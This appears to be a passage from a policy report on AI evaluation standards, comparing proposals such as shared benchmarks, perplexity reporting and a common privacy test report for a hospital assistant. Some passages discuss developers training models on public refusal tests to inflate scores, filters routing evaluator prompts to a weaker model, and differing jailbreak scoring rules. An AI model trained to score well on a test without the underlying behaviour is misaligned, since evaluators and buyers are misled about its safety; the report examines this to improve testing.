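OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, proposes "common measurements and incident reporting protocols" across the industry as part of a system of national and international standards. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) says the proposal concerns leading models and AI that improves itself. Its focus therefore differs from that of the privacy and explainability tests in this report.

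In another policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. This could produce an agreement sooner than legislation would, but the companies would be helping to set the tests that people use to judge them. For this reason, one interviewee in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* wanted governments to work with technical experts from outside industry.

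Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November 2026. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements. Perplexity comes from the same loss that membership-inference attacks use:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct next fragment of text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. If it gives each one a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. To compare perplexities fairly, developers would have to use the same text and account for the different ways their models divide it into fragments.

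Perplexity is meant to track capability, which could help developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't measure safety. A model could predict text extremely well and still give a patient's diagnosis to her employer, so agreeing on this measure would not make it possible to compare how well models protect privacy.

The proposals standardise different things:

| Proposal | What would become common | What could still differ |
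|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | The description of each benchmark | The tests and how people run them |
| NAAIMES guidance | The steps for running and recording automated tests | The choice of tests, and much of the safety testing outside its scope |
| European code | The evidence that an evaluation must provide | The benchmarks |
| Frontier AI auditing | Levels of assurance and the structure of reports | The tests each auditor chooses |
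| Perplexity | One measure of capability | All measures of safety |

### The case for one test and the case for several

Stanford HAI points out that a few shared capability benchmarks let people compare models, check results independently and follow progress over time. If every developer reported results from the same privacy test, run under the same conditions, a hospital could at least see which models did better on that test.

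A common test would give developers a reason to train for it. Suppose developers all report how often their models refuse the same 500 public requests. One developer trains its model on those requests and raises its refusal rate from 80% to 99%, but the rate on 500 new requests of the same kind rises only from 80% to 82%.

NAAIMES recommends keeping the requests private, which reduces this risk but also stops outsiders from checking whether the requests are reasonable. A test's owner could publish a sample for inspection and keep the rest private, but the private requests may still have to pass through the developer's servers.

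*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent evaluators of Claude Fable 5 withheld private prompts because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's filters also blocked some prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a score for "Fable 5" could include answers from both models. Such a score is appropriate for testing the product that customers receive, but not for measuring the underlying model.

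A single test also becomes less useful as models improve. HELM Safety, for example, already does a poor job of distinguishing between recent models. A harder version would solve this, but its scores couldn't be compared with earlier ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index ran into this problem when it replaced most of its indicators, because nobody could tell how much of the fall in scores reflected a real decline in transparency.

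A more basic objection is that a single test would impose a single definition of safety. JailbreakBench's scoring rule doesn't count general explanations of crimes against a developer, while the ForbiddenQuestions rule counts almost any answer. A company that wanted a good score would train its chatbot to behave differently depending on the rule, and someone would have to justify choosing that behaviour for everyone.

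Using several tests avoids making one definition official but makes selective reporting easier. Suppose two developers each run ten tests on equally safe models, and the scores vary randomly around the same level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer reports its average score and the other reports only its best, the second developer's model will look about 7.7 points better on average. This advantage would grow with more tests.

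### A common report with different tests

A better arrangement would combine a few shared tests with others that suit each product, and require the same information about all of them. Developers would list the tests in advance and report every result. A report on the hospital's assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property tested | Whether the assistant sends patient information to the right people |
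| Not covered | Memorised training data and guesses about personal traits |
| System | Exact model version, instructions, tools and filters |
| Requests | 200 that it should fulfil and 200 that it should refuse |
| Judge | Model and full instructions; agreement with clinicians on 91 of 100 labelled answers |
| Wrong disclosures | 12 of 200, or 6% (95% interval about 3.5% to 10%) |
| Wrong refusals | 30 of 200, or 15% (95% interval about 11% to 21%) |
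| Other privacy tests run | Names and results of every test, including poor results |

If two suppliers completed this report using different requests, their percentages still wouldn't be directly comparable, but the hospital would know why. It could then ask both suppliers to run the same 400 requests on their own systems. If they published the responses, the hospital could also apply its own scoring rule to both sets, which would remove the differences between judges that changed many results in earlier sections.

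Some information should stay private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving readers enough to understand results and use them responsibly. UK AISI's summary adds that evaluators may need to withhold dangerous material or successful attack methods. A hospital couldn't publish its patients' records, but it could use invented records or let an auditor inspect the real responses.

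Detailed reports are also harder for small developers to afford. According to UK AISI, the French evaluation institute recommends first identifying the decision that a test will inform, and running inexpensive tests before larger ones. Before choosing an assistant for appointment letters, the hospital needs to know whether the assistant reveals diagnoses in them, but it doesn't need results on every kind of misuse.

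The choice of shared tests should also depend on how well researchers can measure each property. Transparency already has a common set of questions, although some companies decline to answer them. For privacy, developers could start by reporting memorisation and inappropriate disclosure separately. It is too early to choose one test of explainability, because measures of faithfulness still give conflicting results and sometimes do no better than chance. Reporting several would be less convenient, but making one official would give companies a reason to train for a measure that may be wrong.

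Voluntary reporting will probably remain uneven if companies lose sales by publishing bad results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggests legal protection for companies that report in good faith. It also warns that publicising gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance, and that stricter requirements could fall hardest on smaller developers. Large buyers can also change the incentives. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, and a group of hospitals could similarly refuse to consider any assistant without a privacy report.
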